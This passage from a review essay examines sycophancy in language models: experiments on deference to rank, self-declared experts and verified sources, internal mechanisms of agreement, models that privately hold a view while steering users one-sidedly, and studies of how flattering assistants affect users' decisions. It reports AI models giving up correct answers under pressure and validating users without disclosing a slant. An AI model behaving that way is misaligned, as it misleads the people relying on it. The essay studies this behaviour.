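Making the stronger model senior produced a clear hierarchy, but making the weaker one senior did not. Barkett concludes that capability matters more than assigned rank. The table supports this only weakly, because with equal ranks the stronger model changed its rating almost as often as the weaker one. GPT-3.5 Turbo also changed its rating about as often whatever its rank, so rank labels may simply not affect it. The rates may be higher in mixed pairs because two copies of one model often give the same rating and have nothing to revise, while different models probably disagree more.

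A model that moves its rating towards a partner's isn't necessarily making a mistake, since a film review has no single correct score. And a "senior expert" has both rank and expertise, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Users who say they are experts

Assistants mostly learn about a user's expertise from the user. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested how much users' claims of expertise affect seven small open-weight models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects and put a wrong opinion before each one, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options, and individual models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%.

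In other versions, the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced student of the subject. An advanced user might claim to be an authority known for solving the field's hardest problems. Wang and colleagues report that these claims changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, although their detailed results include a 7.2-point change in Pythia, an older model trained only to predict text. But the other six models agreed slightly less with the advanced user than with the beginner.

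The researchers found a similar pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. Its activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, were almost identical for intermediate and advanced users. They were clearly different when a user gave an opinion without making any claim about expertise.

In these small models, whether the opinion was the user's own mattered more than whether the user claimed to be an expert. When the prompt said "they believe" instead of "I believe", agreement fell by 13.6 points on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that models treat "I believe" as a direct appeal from the user and "they believe" as a detached report. Shapira and colleagues likewise found that an unsupported claim has more influence when it comes from the user than from a neutral third party.

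### Physicians, professors and verified sources

The results look very different when the expert is someone outside the conversation. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to exam questions in algebra, law and medicine, such as "A Professor thinks the answer is B". They used four levels of seniority in each field and tested 11 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Wrong endorsements generally did more harm when they came from more senior people.

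The clearest example is a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without help. The table shows the percentage-point change in its accuracy after an endorsement.

| Who endorsed the answer | Wrong answer endorsed | Right answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 | −12.7 |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 | −4.9 |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 | +11.6 |
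| Board-certified physician | −35.6 | +38.1 |

The model became less accurate when a student endorsed the right answer, and so did two of Google's Gemma models when a first-year student endorsed it. The models seem to have treated a student's endorsement as evidence against the answer. Perhaps they learned this from textbooks and stories in which teachers correct students' mistakes.

Trusting a physician more than a student is reasonable, so the question is whether the model's trust rises in step with likely knowledge. Suppose a person picks the right one of four options with probability q, and any mistakes are spread evenly over the other three. Their endorsement should multiply the odds of the endorsed answer, compared with any one alternative, by

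3q / (1 − q)

If, to use invented figures, a first-year student is right 35% of the time, a chief resident 80% and a physician 85%, the factors are about 1.6, 12 and 17. Most of the increase should therefore come between the student and the resident, who is already a qualified doctor. The model's accuracy instead changed most between the resident and the physician. Unless residents know far less than physicians, the model gave the top title more weight than a physician's knowledge could justify, which is some evidence for the imitation account.

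In another experiment, however, Mammen and colleagues recorded models' activations for answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, with no titles attached. When they subtracted the difference between the two sets of activations, the models were less likely to follow a physician's wrong answer. The models therefore seem to connect the title "physician" with sounding knowledgeable, which is closer to the evidence account.

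Qwen 2.5 14B was an exception on the algebra questions, where wrong endorsements raised its accuracy by 11 to 19 points, whoever gave them. Mammen and colleagues took each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the options, without letting it write out its reasoning, and several models started with very low scores. The models might resist wrong endorsements better if they could work through the problem first.

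An expert's credentials may also matter less than the confident statement that follows them. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which fictitious academics from well-known universities endorsed wrong answers. They estimated how much each word in the prompt contributed to the model's choice. In four of five models, the statement "The correct answer is A" accounted for a larger share of the expert's influence when the model accepted the wrong answer than when it didn't. However, the statement went on to mention a "renowned authority", and every prompt included credentials, so the study can't show how the models would have treated the same claim from an unknown person.

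Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared the influence of an outside source with that of a user on eight larger and newer models. They asked trivia questions and added a wrong answer, which came either from "the verified source" or from a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure". When the wrong answer came from the verified source, seven of the eight models changed between 45% and 88% of their originally correct answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 0.6%.

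The self-declared expert usually had much less influence than the verified source. With GPT-5.4, the verified source raised the rate of wrong answers by 34.5 points, while the self-declared expert lowered it by 3.1. With Grok 4.20, the verified source raised it by 79.6 points and the self-declared expert by 0.8. The difference was smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3.1, and OLMo 2 responded about equally to both.

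The two prompts also differed in confidence, since the user was only "pretty sure". This could matter because Kumar and Chopra found that hedged suggestions from a source changed fewer answers than verified ones. They therefore ran another test on three of the models, quoting the same claim from either a verified expert source or the user. The source still had more influence in all three, so confidence doesn't explain the whole difference.

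Kumar and Chopra also tested whether models process endorsements from a source and from a user in the same way. They measured how each kind of endorsement changed a model's activations, then removed one of these two patterns at a time. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 70 points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. The two patterns had similarly separate effects in GPT-OSS. Their effects were less distinct in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source pattern reduced agreement with the user by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user pattern did.

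The two patterns have a lot in common, though. Adding a pattern derived from source endorsements to GPT-OSS made it give in to a persistent user in 91% of conversations, up from 39%. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model trained to resist pressure from users will also reject a false document. Some of the strongest deference in these experiments has nothing to do with power, because a verified source has no rank and can't reward or punish the model.

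### Why the results conflict

| Study | What the researchers varied | Who deferred | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijjini and colleagues | Rank of characters played by models | Lower-ranking characters, in all six models | 1.6 to 6.4 points for persuasion, 2.0 to 3.7 for unsafe requests |
| Barkett | Credentials of two copies of one model | The junior copy | Moved in 59% of trials, against 24% for the senior |
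| Wang and colleagues | User's claimed expertise | All seven models, almost regardless of expertise | At most 4.4 points by their account, or 7.2 in their detailed results |
| Wang and colleagues | "I believe" or "they believe" | All seven models, more to "I believe" | 13.6 points on average |
| Mammen and colleagues | Seniority of an outside endorser | Most of 11 models, more to senior people | Up to 35.6 points of accuracy lost in DeepSeek-R1 on one medical test, against 1.9 with a first-year student |
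| Kumar and Chopra | Verified source or self-declared expert | Most of eight models, more to the source | 34.5 points more wrong answers in GPT-5.4 with the source, 3.1 fewer with the user |

The sharpest conflict is between Wang and colleagues, who found that expertise hardly matters, and Mammen and colleagues, who found that it matters a great deal. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) try to explain this conflict in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. Two of them also worked on *Who Endorsed It?*, so they are defending their own result. They point out that Wang and colleagues described levels of skill, whereas a title like "board-certified physician" has a recognised place in a hierarchy. They also argue that the expertise claimed in Wang and colleagues' study didn't always suit the question, and that users there stated their own expertise, which anyone can do.

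The results from Wang and colleagues support the last explanation. They reran their prompts with the expertise attributed to someone other than the user and kept the descriptions otherwise the same. The four models with assistant training now agreed 6 to 11 points more with an advanced person than with a beginner, even without formal titles or a recognised hierarchy.

Discounting credentials that people give themselves is sensible, since anyone can type "I am a professor". The evidence account predicts this if the model has learned how unreliable such claims are. The imitation account predicts it less clearly, because people in conversation usually accept what others say about their jobs. Developers may also have trained newer models specifically to resist users. GPT-5.4 and the small models in the earlier study both gave little weight to a user's claimed expertise, but the small models often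 adopted the user's wrong answer regardless, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed its answers in response to users.

Results from models without assistant training also complicate the imitation account. Wang and colleagues tested three such models and found no consistent preference for experts, even when the expert was someone other than the user. If models learn deference to experts from ordinary text, these three should have shown it, though they may have failed to because they were older and weaker. Yao and colleagues, however, found that models trained only to predict text deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger.

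Nguyen and colleagues found that assistant training increased agreement with experts. When two experts backed the same wrong answer, Llama 3.0 8B followed them 61% of the time before assistant training and 96% after it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 81% and 90%. Vijjini and colleagues found that preference training made no significant difference to the effect of rank. Both findings may be right, because Vijjini and colleagues compared models before and after preference training alone, while Nguyen and colleagues' comparison also included training on example answers, which could have caused the increase. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't include a low-ranking speaker for comparison, so the models may have become more likely to agree with anyone, not just experts.

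### Rank without expertise

No study here has tested how an assistant responds to a user with high rank but no relevant knowledge, the case that would best separate the imitation account from the evidence account. Vijjini and colleagues came closest, since a bishop doesn't necessarily know more than a priest about the topic under discussion, but their models were playing both characters.

Researchers could separate the effects of rank and expertise by testing a hospital's assistant on questions about drug doses. The user would suggest the same wrong dose each time, but would be the hospital's chief executive, a receptionist, a senior pharmacist or a trainee pharmacist in different versions. If models imitate deference to rank, the chief executive should sway the assistant more than the receptionist, although neither is likely to know the dose. If models only weigh evidence, those two should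 have the same small influence, and the pharmacists should have more. The approval account gives no reason to expect a difference between the chief executive and the receptionist, unless training rewarded agreement with users who mention a high position.

How the assistant learns the user's rank would also matter. In these studies, a line in the prompt stated the title or expertise. A company could instead connect its assistant to the staff directory, so that the assistant doesn't have to rely on the user's word. If models discount credentials that users claim for themselves, a verified rank might have much more influence, and the existing results for users could understate the problem.

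None of these studies tested real rank in a live deployment, where a senior user might also decide whether the company keeps the product. A company could look for deference in its own records by comparing how often its assistant corrects executives and junior staff who make similar mistakes. But executives probably ask different questions, so sending identical questions from accounts of different rank would be a better test.

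## Where does the comparison with a subordinate break down?

An employee usually knows who the boss is before either of them speaks, but an AI assistant has to work out its standing relative to the user from a few lines of text, in which it may be asked to act as a servant, a friend or a teacher. Du and colleagues, who study communication, give this as one of several reasons to think that human and AI sycophancy are similar only in appearance.

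### Deliberate, ranked and witnessed

On one account, human flatterers act on purpose. They pick someone who can help them, learn what that person likes to hear, and may steer the conversation towards something they can praise. A language model has no interests to pursue. Its agreement results from its training and mostly comes after the user has stated a view. People can also flatter each other, whereas users have little reason to flatter an assistant.

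Du and colleagues also point to differences in rank and witnesses. Employees and managers share an understanding of who may say what to whom, which limits how far flattery can go, whereas an assistant's role can change from one message to the next. Colleagues who overhear an employee's flattery may mock the flatterer, but usually nobody else is reading an assistant's conversation with a user.

The point about rank has some experimental support. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a model on the same items under three prompts. On topics that elicited sycophancy, the model agreed 93% of the time when the prompt set up a casual chat with a friend, 5% when it assigned no role, and 2% when it asked for an expert's honest assessment. Friends are equals, so in this test the model agreed most where there was no hierarchy.

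Other parts of the case are overstated. Du and colleagues hold that models apply the same tendencies to every user, but Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that encouraged harmful urges only in the 2% of simulated users who welcomed it. Privacy depends on the product, because a developer can store conversations and an employer can put an assistant in a shared channel.

### Agreement without a motive

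A model could lack any motive and still end up behaving like a flatterer, because selection can produce the same result as intention. Suppose 30% of a firm's recruits agree with their superiors by temperament, and at each of five promotions agreeable people are 1.5 times as likely to move up. Among those who reach the top, the odds of being agreeable are

(0.3 / 0.7) × 1.5⁵ ≈ 3.25

so about 76% of them are agreeable, although none of them ever set out to flatter anyone. Preference training does something similar to answers when it multiplies the odds of the ones that raters prefer. Employees who follow unspoken beliefs about what is safe to say to a boss may not be calculating anything either.

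A selected habit, unlike a motive, should persist when flattery no longer brings a reward. The habit persisted in the audience experiment by Shapira and colleagues, where hiding the answer from the user made little difference. The instructions also stated that only factual accuracy counted and that the user's approval would never affect the model's score or training. Models that had ignored the instructions would have produced the same result, so the researchers added a second decision to some prompts. One option earned points only if the user received the response, and the other earned a fixed number either way. The models did take the audience into account in this second decision.

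This is good evidence against a wish to please the user in the moment, and it fits selection, but it doesn't establish that the selection was by approval. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy they measured was present before preference training began. Yao and colleagues describe an older dispute in which one team found sycophancy in models trained only on text and a later test of OpenAI's base models did not. Selection by approval also has trouble explaining why models defer to textbooks more readily than to users, since textbooks don't rate answers. Raters may have rewarded answers that followed a reliable source, but then the models would have learned something broader than pleasing the user.

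### The user as a source of evidence

On the evidence account, the user matters mainly as someone who has made a claim. Shapira and colleagues support this mainly with the finding that models favoured credible outsiders, such as professors and textbooks, over users. Models did so even when the outsider and the user contradicted each other and the researchers swapped the wrong options between them, so that neither always had the more tempting one. A lookup tool was among the most persuasive sources. A user who passed on the tool's output moved most models nearly as much as the tool did, which suggests that the models responded more to the apparent evidence than to the speaker.

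Shapira and colleagues prompted models to be less agreeable. The prompts mentioned only the user's claims, but the models deferred less to experts, textbooks and tools as well as to users. In the frontier models, the two declines had a correlation of 0.87. A developer who measures only resistance to users could therefore mistake a stubborn model for an honest one.

The researchers looked for the same link inside two small open-weight models. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the model's loss on a sycophantic answer, meaning how much less likely that answer would become:

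change in loss ≈ −w × ∂loss/∂w

They set aside the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and took the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest. Then they repeated the selection using only claims from reliable outside sources, with no user opinion in the prompt. The two sets shared 30% of their weights in Qwen 2.5 7B and 39% in Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 70% and 85%, so the overlap between the two kinds of deference was a little under half of what would be expected from a single mechanism. A set chosen for recalling facts shared only about 1%.

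The account explains sycophancy only if the model gives users' claims more weight than they deserve. *Pander Score* uses questions on which users are unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, so a shift toward the user's answer is hard to defend as learning. On a question with four options, a source that is right 90% of the time should multiply the odds of the answer it backs by 3 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 27. But when a user wrote "I believe the answer is" to Llama 3.1 8B and named a wrong option, the log-odds of that option rose by 5.59 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 270. To deserve that much weight, the user would have to be right about 99% of the time.

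Some of the test prompts said only that the user would be pleased if the answer were B, which is no evidence that it is. Llama gave way to these wishes 57.7% of the time, about as often as to statements of belief or doubt (57.4%). Qwen gave way to wishes more often than to such statements (73.6% against 51.3%). Seeking the user's approval explains these results better than treating the user's words as evidence does. When a short instruction told Llama to check the user's claims before agreeing, it gave way to wishes only 4.3% of the time, but it still gave way 79.2% of the time to users who claimed to have reasons for a wrong answer. Llama could therefore treat wishes and arguments differently, but without the instruction it often gave way to both.

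### Agreement when the model is sure

Psychologists have long distinguished two reasons why people conform. Under normative influence they want to avoid conflict, and under informational influence they are unsure and think the other person knows better. Either could lead an employee to agree with a manager. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate the two in seven models. (This is a different team from the one that tested agents' reports to users.)

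They put each multiple-choice question to a model 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and measured how much the answers varied using entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers that went to each option. If the model always picks B, H is 0. If it picks B 90% of the time and C otherwise, H is about 0.47, and an even split between the two gives 1. The researchers then asked the model to choose between its original answer and a new, wrong option. They counted switching at H = 0 as pure sycophancy and attributed the extra switching at higher values to uncertainty.

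| Questions | Average of seven models, H = 0 | Average, H above 0 | GPT-5.4, H = 0 | GPT-5.4, H above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty clearly affects switching, but a good deal of switching remains without it. "Pure sycophancy" is a doubtful name for the remainder, because the standard prompt only asked the model to consider an alternative, without claiming that it was right. Consistent answers may also hide some uncertainty. Even at H = 0, the models switched almost three times as often on diagnosis as on economics. That difference would be odd if only a trained tendency to please were left, but it makes sense if the models were less certain about medicine than their consistency suggested.

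The extra switching under uncertainty does little to distinguish between the explanations either, because preference training also has its largest effect when a model is unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't tell how much of the switching came from assistant training.

Models generally switched more when the prompt attributed the new option to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Guo, Yan and colleagues describe this as an effect of the user's perceived expertise, but these are third parties, who have also been more persuasive than users in other experiments.

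### Shared and separate mechanisms

If a single mechanism handled every claim, developers could not make a model resist users without also making it ignore reliable sources. But Kumar and Chopra reduced deference to users and deference to sources largely separately in several models, which seems to contradict Shapira and colleagues.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. Kumar and Chopra found that the activation patterns for users and for sources pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. They suggest that the two patterns share a large part, which reflects that someone has endorsed an answer, and differ in a small part that depends on who it was. They did not isolate the shared part, so this remains an interpretation, but it fits the partial overlap in Shapira and colleagues' weights. The two teams also used different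 models and interventions.

A developer may therefore be able to reduce deference to users alone, but nobody has yet shown how to do so without drawbacks. Kumar and Chopra made models less likely to follow a wrong source but did not test whether those models still accepted correct ones.

The evidence account also seems to apply only to factual claims. Zeroing the 1,000 weights had no consistent effect on overly positive feedback or on validation in personal advice. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that models represent undeserved agreement, deserved agreement and praise distinctly.

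Giving way on facts can also differ from giving way on opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise when a model had given way on a fact, then tested it on opinions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.91 in Gemma 3 12B, almost as well as a probe trained on opinions (0.93). In Llama 3.1 8B it scored only 0.61, against 0.92 for the probe trained on opinions. An explanation that works for one model's factual errors may therefore not apply to its opinions, or to another model.

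### Opinions the model doesn't voice

Opinion conformity in the full human sense requires a view of one's own to suppress. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, looked for such views using 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first forced each of six models to pick a side. In fresh conversations, a user then leaned one way or the other, and judges' scores showed how strongly each reply backed the model's own pick, from −4 to +4. If a is the score when the user leans towards that pick and b the score when the user leans away from it, then

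model's influence = (a + b) / 2

user's influence = (a − b) / 2

A model that scores +3 and −3 follows the user, and one that scores +3 both times pushes its own side regardless.

On public policy questions, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user. Grok 4.6 leaned towards its own choice, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. The claim that assistants behave like subordinates would be wrong for half of these models.

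Ministral comes closest to the employee who privately disagrees. It followed the user's political lean almost perfectly, yet a probe could still identify the model's own side from its activations with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. But the probe detects which side the model picks when forced to choose, which need not be a conviction it is holding back. The user may also have wanted help that starts from their own position, since the question has no right answer.

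The models also sometimes influenced users. When a user discussing a hypothetical case leaned against the option the model had picked, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the two agreed. Of the critical replies, 85% never mentioned that the model had its own view. A user who takes such a reply as neutral gives the assistant more authority than they realise.

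### Users who treat the assistant as the boss

Other users hand over authority openly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on several scales from none to severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of similar conversations. One scale measured "authority projection", which ranges from calling the assistant the expert on some topic to submitting to it completely.

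Severe authority projection was rare, though it occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Some users called the assistant "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Among 539 conversations that the researchers sorted by role, users most often treated the assistant as an expert or mentor. The second most common group consisted of conversations that the classifier had flagged by mistake, in which users made the assistant call them master or act as their servant.

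An assistant can agree too much even with a user who treats it as a mentor. The comparison with a subordinate fits this case poorly, because the user is the one deferring. In conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, the risk most often came from the assistant validating what they already thought. Severe risks of this kind appeared in 0.076% of all conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. When the assistant validates a user who looks up to it, the user may hear their own view repeated as if it were an expert's.

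Training for approval could explain sycophancy. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. However, when Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a preference model (or reward model) to choose among answers to 360 invented prompts, the model neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged risky answers.

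These figures cover one company's product, and two of the four researchers worked for that company. The ratings fell within one severity level of human judgments over 95% of the time, but severe cases were so rare that errors of one level could change their count considerably. Some of the master-and-servant talk was role play. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they couldn't tell whether a user who submitted to the assistant later ignored its advice.

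### What the differences mean for remedies

A manager can promise not to punish bad news, and an employee who believes the promise may speak more freely. To an assistant, the same promise is another instruction, and its effect depends on the model. An instruction to check users' claims before agreeing cut the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave way to users' beliefs and doubts from 57.4% to 21.8%, but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's rate only from 51.3% to 48.3%. Reducing sycophancy in an assistant may therefore require changing its training or the information it receives, whereas remedies for an employee can work by changing expectations.

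| Feature | Employee | Assistant | What this implies for remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Pay and promotion depend on the boss | Has no career, though past ratings may have shaped its answers | Developers need to change what training rewards, because a user has no incentive to offer |
| Fear | May expect a penalty for candour, even from a tolerant boss | Gave way to users even after being told that approval earned nothing | Reassurance may do little, so developers should test such instructions on each model |
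| Memory | Remembers how the boss took earlier bad news | Usually starts afresh, unless the product stores notes about the user | A new conversation without those notes offers a cheap second opinion |
| Audience | Colleagues may notice flattery and think less of both people | Usually only the user reads the answer | Reviewers who sample conversations could replace the missing onlookers, while hiding the answer from the user probably won't help |
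| Who can punish | The boss, directly | The developer, through training, and users only by rating answers or leaving | Protection for dissent has to cover the ratings used in training |

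## What does being agreed with do to the person in charge?

Reducing sycophancy takes effort and can make an assistant less useful, so it is worthwhile only if agreement does some harm. A leader who hears constant praise might believe it and make worse decisions, or might learn to ignore it. A large survey of chief executives points to the first possibility. Experiments with AI users give mixed results, partly because they compare agreeable assistants with very different alternatives.

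### Flattered chief executives

For *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) surveyed chief executives of American public companies with more than $100 million in sales. Of the 1,350 they wrote to in January 2001, 572 replied. The researchers kept 451 of them, mainly excluding those who left their jobs within three years, because a change of strategy takes time to show.

They also surveyed people in a position to flatter these executives, and 3,135 replied. Most were outside directors or senior managers at other companies, and only a small share were the chief executive's own subordinates. On average, respondents said they had complimented the chief executive 3.6 times in the past year in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight on a strategic issue. They had also agreed with the chief executive on strategy an average of 3.3 times without completely sharing the opinion.

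The researchers measured overconfidence by asking chief executives to rate their own strategic judgment and leadership against their peers', then subtracting the average rating other people gave them. More heavily flattered executives overrated themselves more, but the correlation was only 0.24, so flattery accounts for about 6% of the variation in overconfidence. Other people didn't rate the more heavily flattered executives as worse at their jobs.

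Park and colleagues then followed each company's strategy for two years, measuring it by the company's debt, its range of products, and its spending on areas such as advertising, research and equipment. When a company was doing worse than its competitors, chief executives whom flattery had made overconfident changed strategy less. Companies that changed less went on to perform worse, and their boards were more likely to dismiss the chief executive. At poorly performing companies, one standard deviation more flattery ultimately raised the likelihood of dismissal by 64% in relative terms. If 10% of these executives would otherwise have lost their jobs, about 16% would with the extra flattery.

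Flattered executives received as much bad news as anyone else, so withheld bad news doesn't explain the harm flattery did. The researchers think overconfident leaders blame poor results on the economy or on subordinates who carried out the plan badly. Flattery could encourage this. One manager described praising a chief executive for leading a company through a difficult period, without mentioning that industry conditions had improved at the same time.

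The survey shows that flattery, overconfidence and unchanged strategy occur together, and gives some evidence of their order. The questions about flattery covered the year before the strategic decisions, and the results held when the researchers controlled for earlier overconfidence, narcissism and good press. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so something else could explain the pattern. For example, an executive who had publicly committed to a long-term plan might attract more agreement with it and also be slower to abandon it. The 64% figure is especially uncertain because it assumes that every link in the chain is causal.

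Chief executives with more prestigious board seats, degrees and club memberships received more flattery, especially from people of lower status. Their power to influence other people's appointments and pay attracted flatterers from well outside their own chain of command.

### Users who hear that they were right

Experiments can assign agreement at random. Before running their experiments for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. (This Cheng is not Reshidi's co-author.)

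According to the paper's summary, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which is best read as 49 percentage points. In the chart for general advice questions, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and each model's bar shows how far it exceeded that rate. The Decoder reads these differences as 38 to 55 percentage points. A 49% increase on 39% would give only 58%, but adding 49 points gives 88%, more than twice the human rate.

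These rates count only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which for a typical model were 885 of 3,027. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had decided the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Newer models may do better, since Isley and colleagues found that three of them judged a quarrel much the same whether or not the asker described it in the first person.

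Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows the difference, on seven-point scales, between people who got agreement and those who got disagreement.

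| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those who had read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disagreeing one. A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, which supports treating sycophancy and courtesy as separate. People trusted a reply labelled as AI-written less than one they thought a human had written, but it influenced them just as much.

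The researchers instructed the chatbot that disagreed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The study had no group that went without advice, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from agreement making people surer of themselves and how much from condemnation making them less sure. The researchers considered neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval.

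It is also unclear whether the change in the third experiment was for the worse. Forum users had judged the person at fault in the imagined quarrels, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some participants who left the chat feeling more justified may have been right.

The agreeable chatbot rarely gave users a reason to reconsider. It raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disagreeing chatbot did. Even so, similar shares of users in both groups called their chatbot objective or unbiased.

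### Examples that always fit

Selective evidence can mislead someone who reasons perfectly well. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a puzzle adapted from one the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which in this version was that all three numbers are even.

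Suppose a user thinks two rules are equally likely: "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". Suppose also that one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two. The chatbot offers 8-10-12, which the first rule guarantees will fit the pattern and the second makes unlikely. By Bayes' rule, the user's confidence in the first rule should rise to

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

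A second example of the same kind would raise the user's confidence in their guess to 99%. But if the chatbot chose these examples to fit the guess, it would have offered them whichever rule was true, so they contain no information about the rule. A user who knew how the chatbot chose them would stay at 50%.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this result. If the chatbot draws its examples from whatever each user already believes, the average belief of a large group of users stays the same, but each user becomes surer of their own guess. This requires only that users mistake the examples for a fair sample, not that they be vain or engage in wishful thinking.

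In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. They stated a guess and their confidence in it, from 0 to 100, and then received another sequence.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
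| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it normally would, without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one told to confirm people's guesses. Its users found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, and they ended up more confident. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about the sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. The choice of sequences therefore seems to have mattered more than the praise.

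The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot. Wason found that people working alone also mostly test examples that fit their guess, so the participants might have done no better without one. The ordinary chatbot may also have treated a stated guess as a request for help in checking it, rather than trying to please the user.

### Slanted advice that narrowed disagreement

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without AI. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, most of them for real money. One decision was how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and others involved investing, saving and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

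The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised favored the user's side. If people had taken its arguments at face value, one might expect those with opposite leanings to end up further apart. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that they would.

Instead the two groups moved closer. For each decision, the researchers compared the chatbot's effect on people leaning towards a higher answer with its effect on people leaning towards a lower one, in standard deviations:

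change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 ≈ −0.22

Without the chatbot, the gap was about 1.03 standard deviations, so advice closed roughly a fifth of it. The estimates were in the direction of convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, though many were too imprecise to be conclusive on their own. Moral decisions did not differ significantly from the rest. On questions with a correct answer, people who used the chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. Their confidence also rose, so greater confidence after talking to an assistant isn't necessarily a sign of harm.

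A third group used a chatbot instructed to help people feel confident in the view they already leaned toward. Its slant was 59 points instead of 29, and 77% of its considerations supported the user. In this group, the gap shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change. More sycophancy therefore removed most of the convergence but didn't push people further apart than they would have been without advice.

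Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary slant did no harm on average because users discounted it, as in their theory. Suppose one user plans to send the stranger $2.50 and another plans to send $0.50. The chatbot would honestly suggest $1.50 to both, but it moves each suggestion 40 cents towards the user's own figure, to $1.90 and $1.10. Each user then settles halfway between their original figure and what they think the chatbot would honestly suggest.

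| | First user | Second user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | $2.50 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Takes the advice at face value | $2.20 | $0.80 | $1.40 |
| Expects the slant and corrects for it | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
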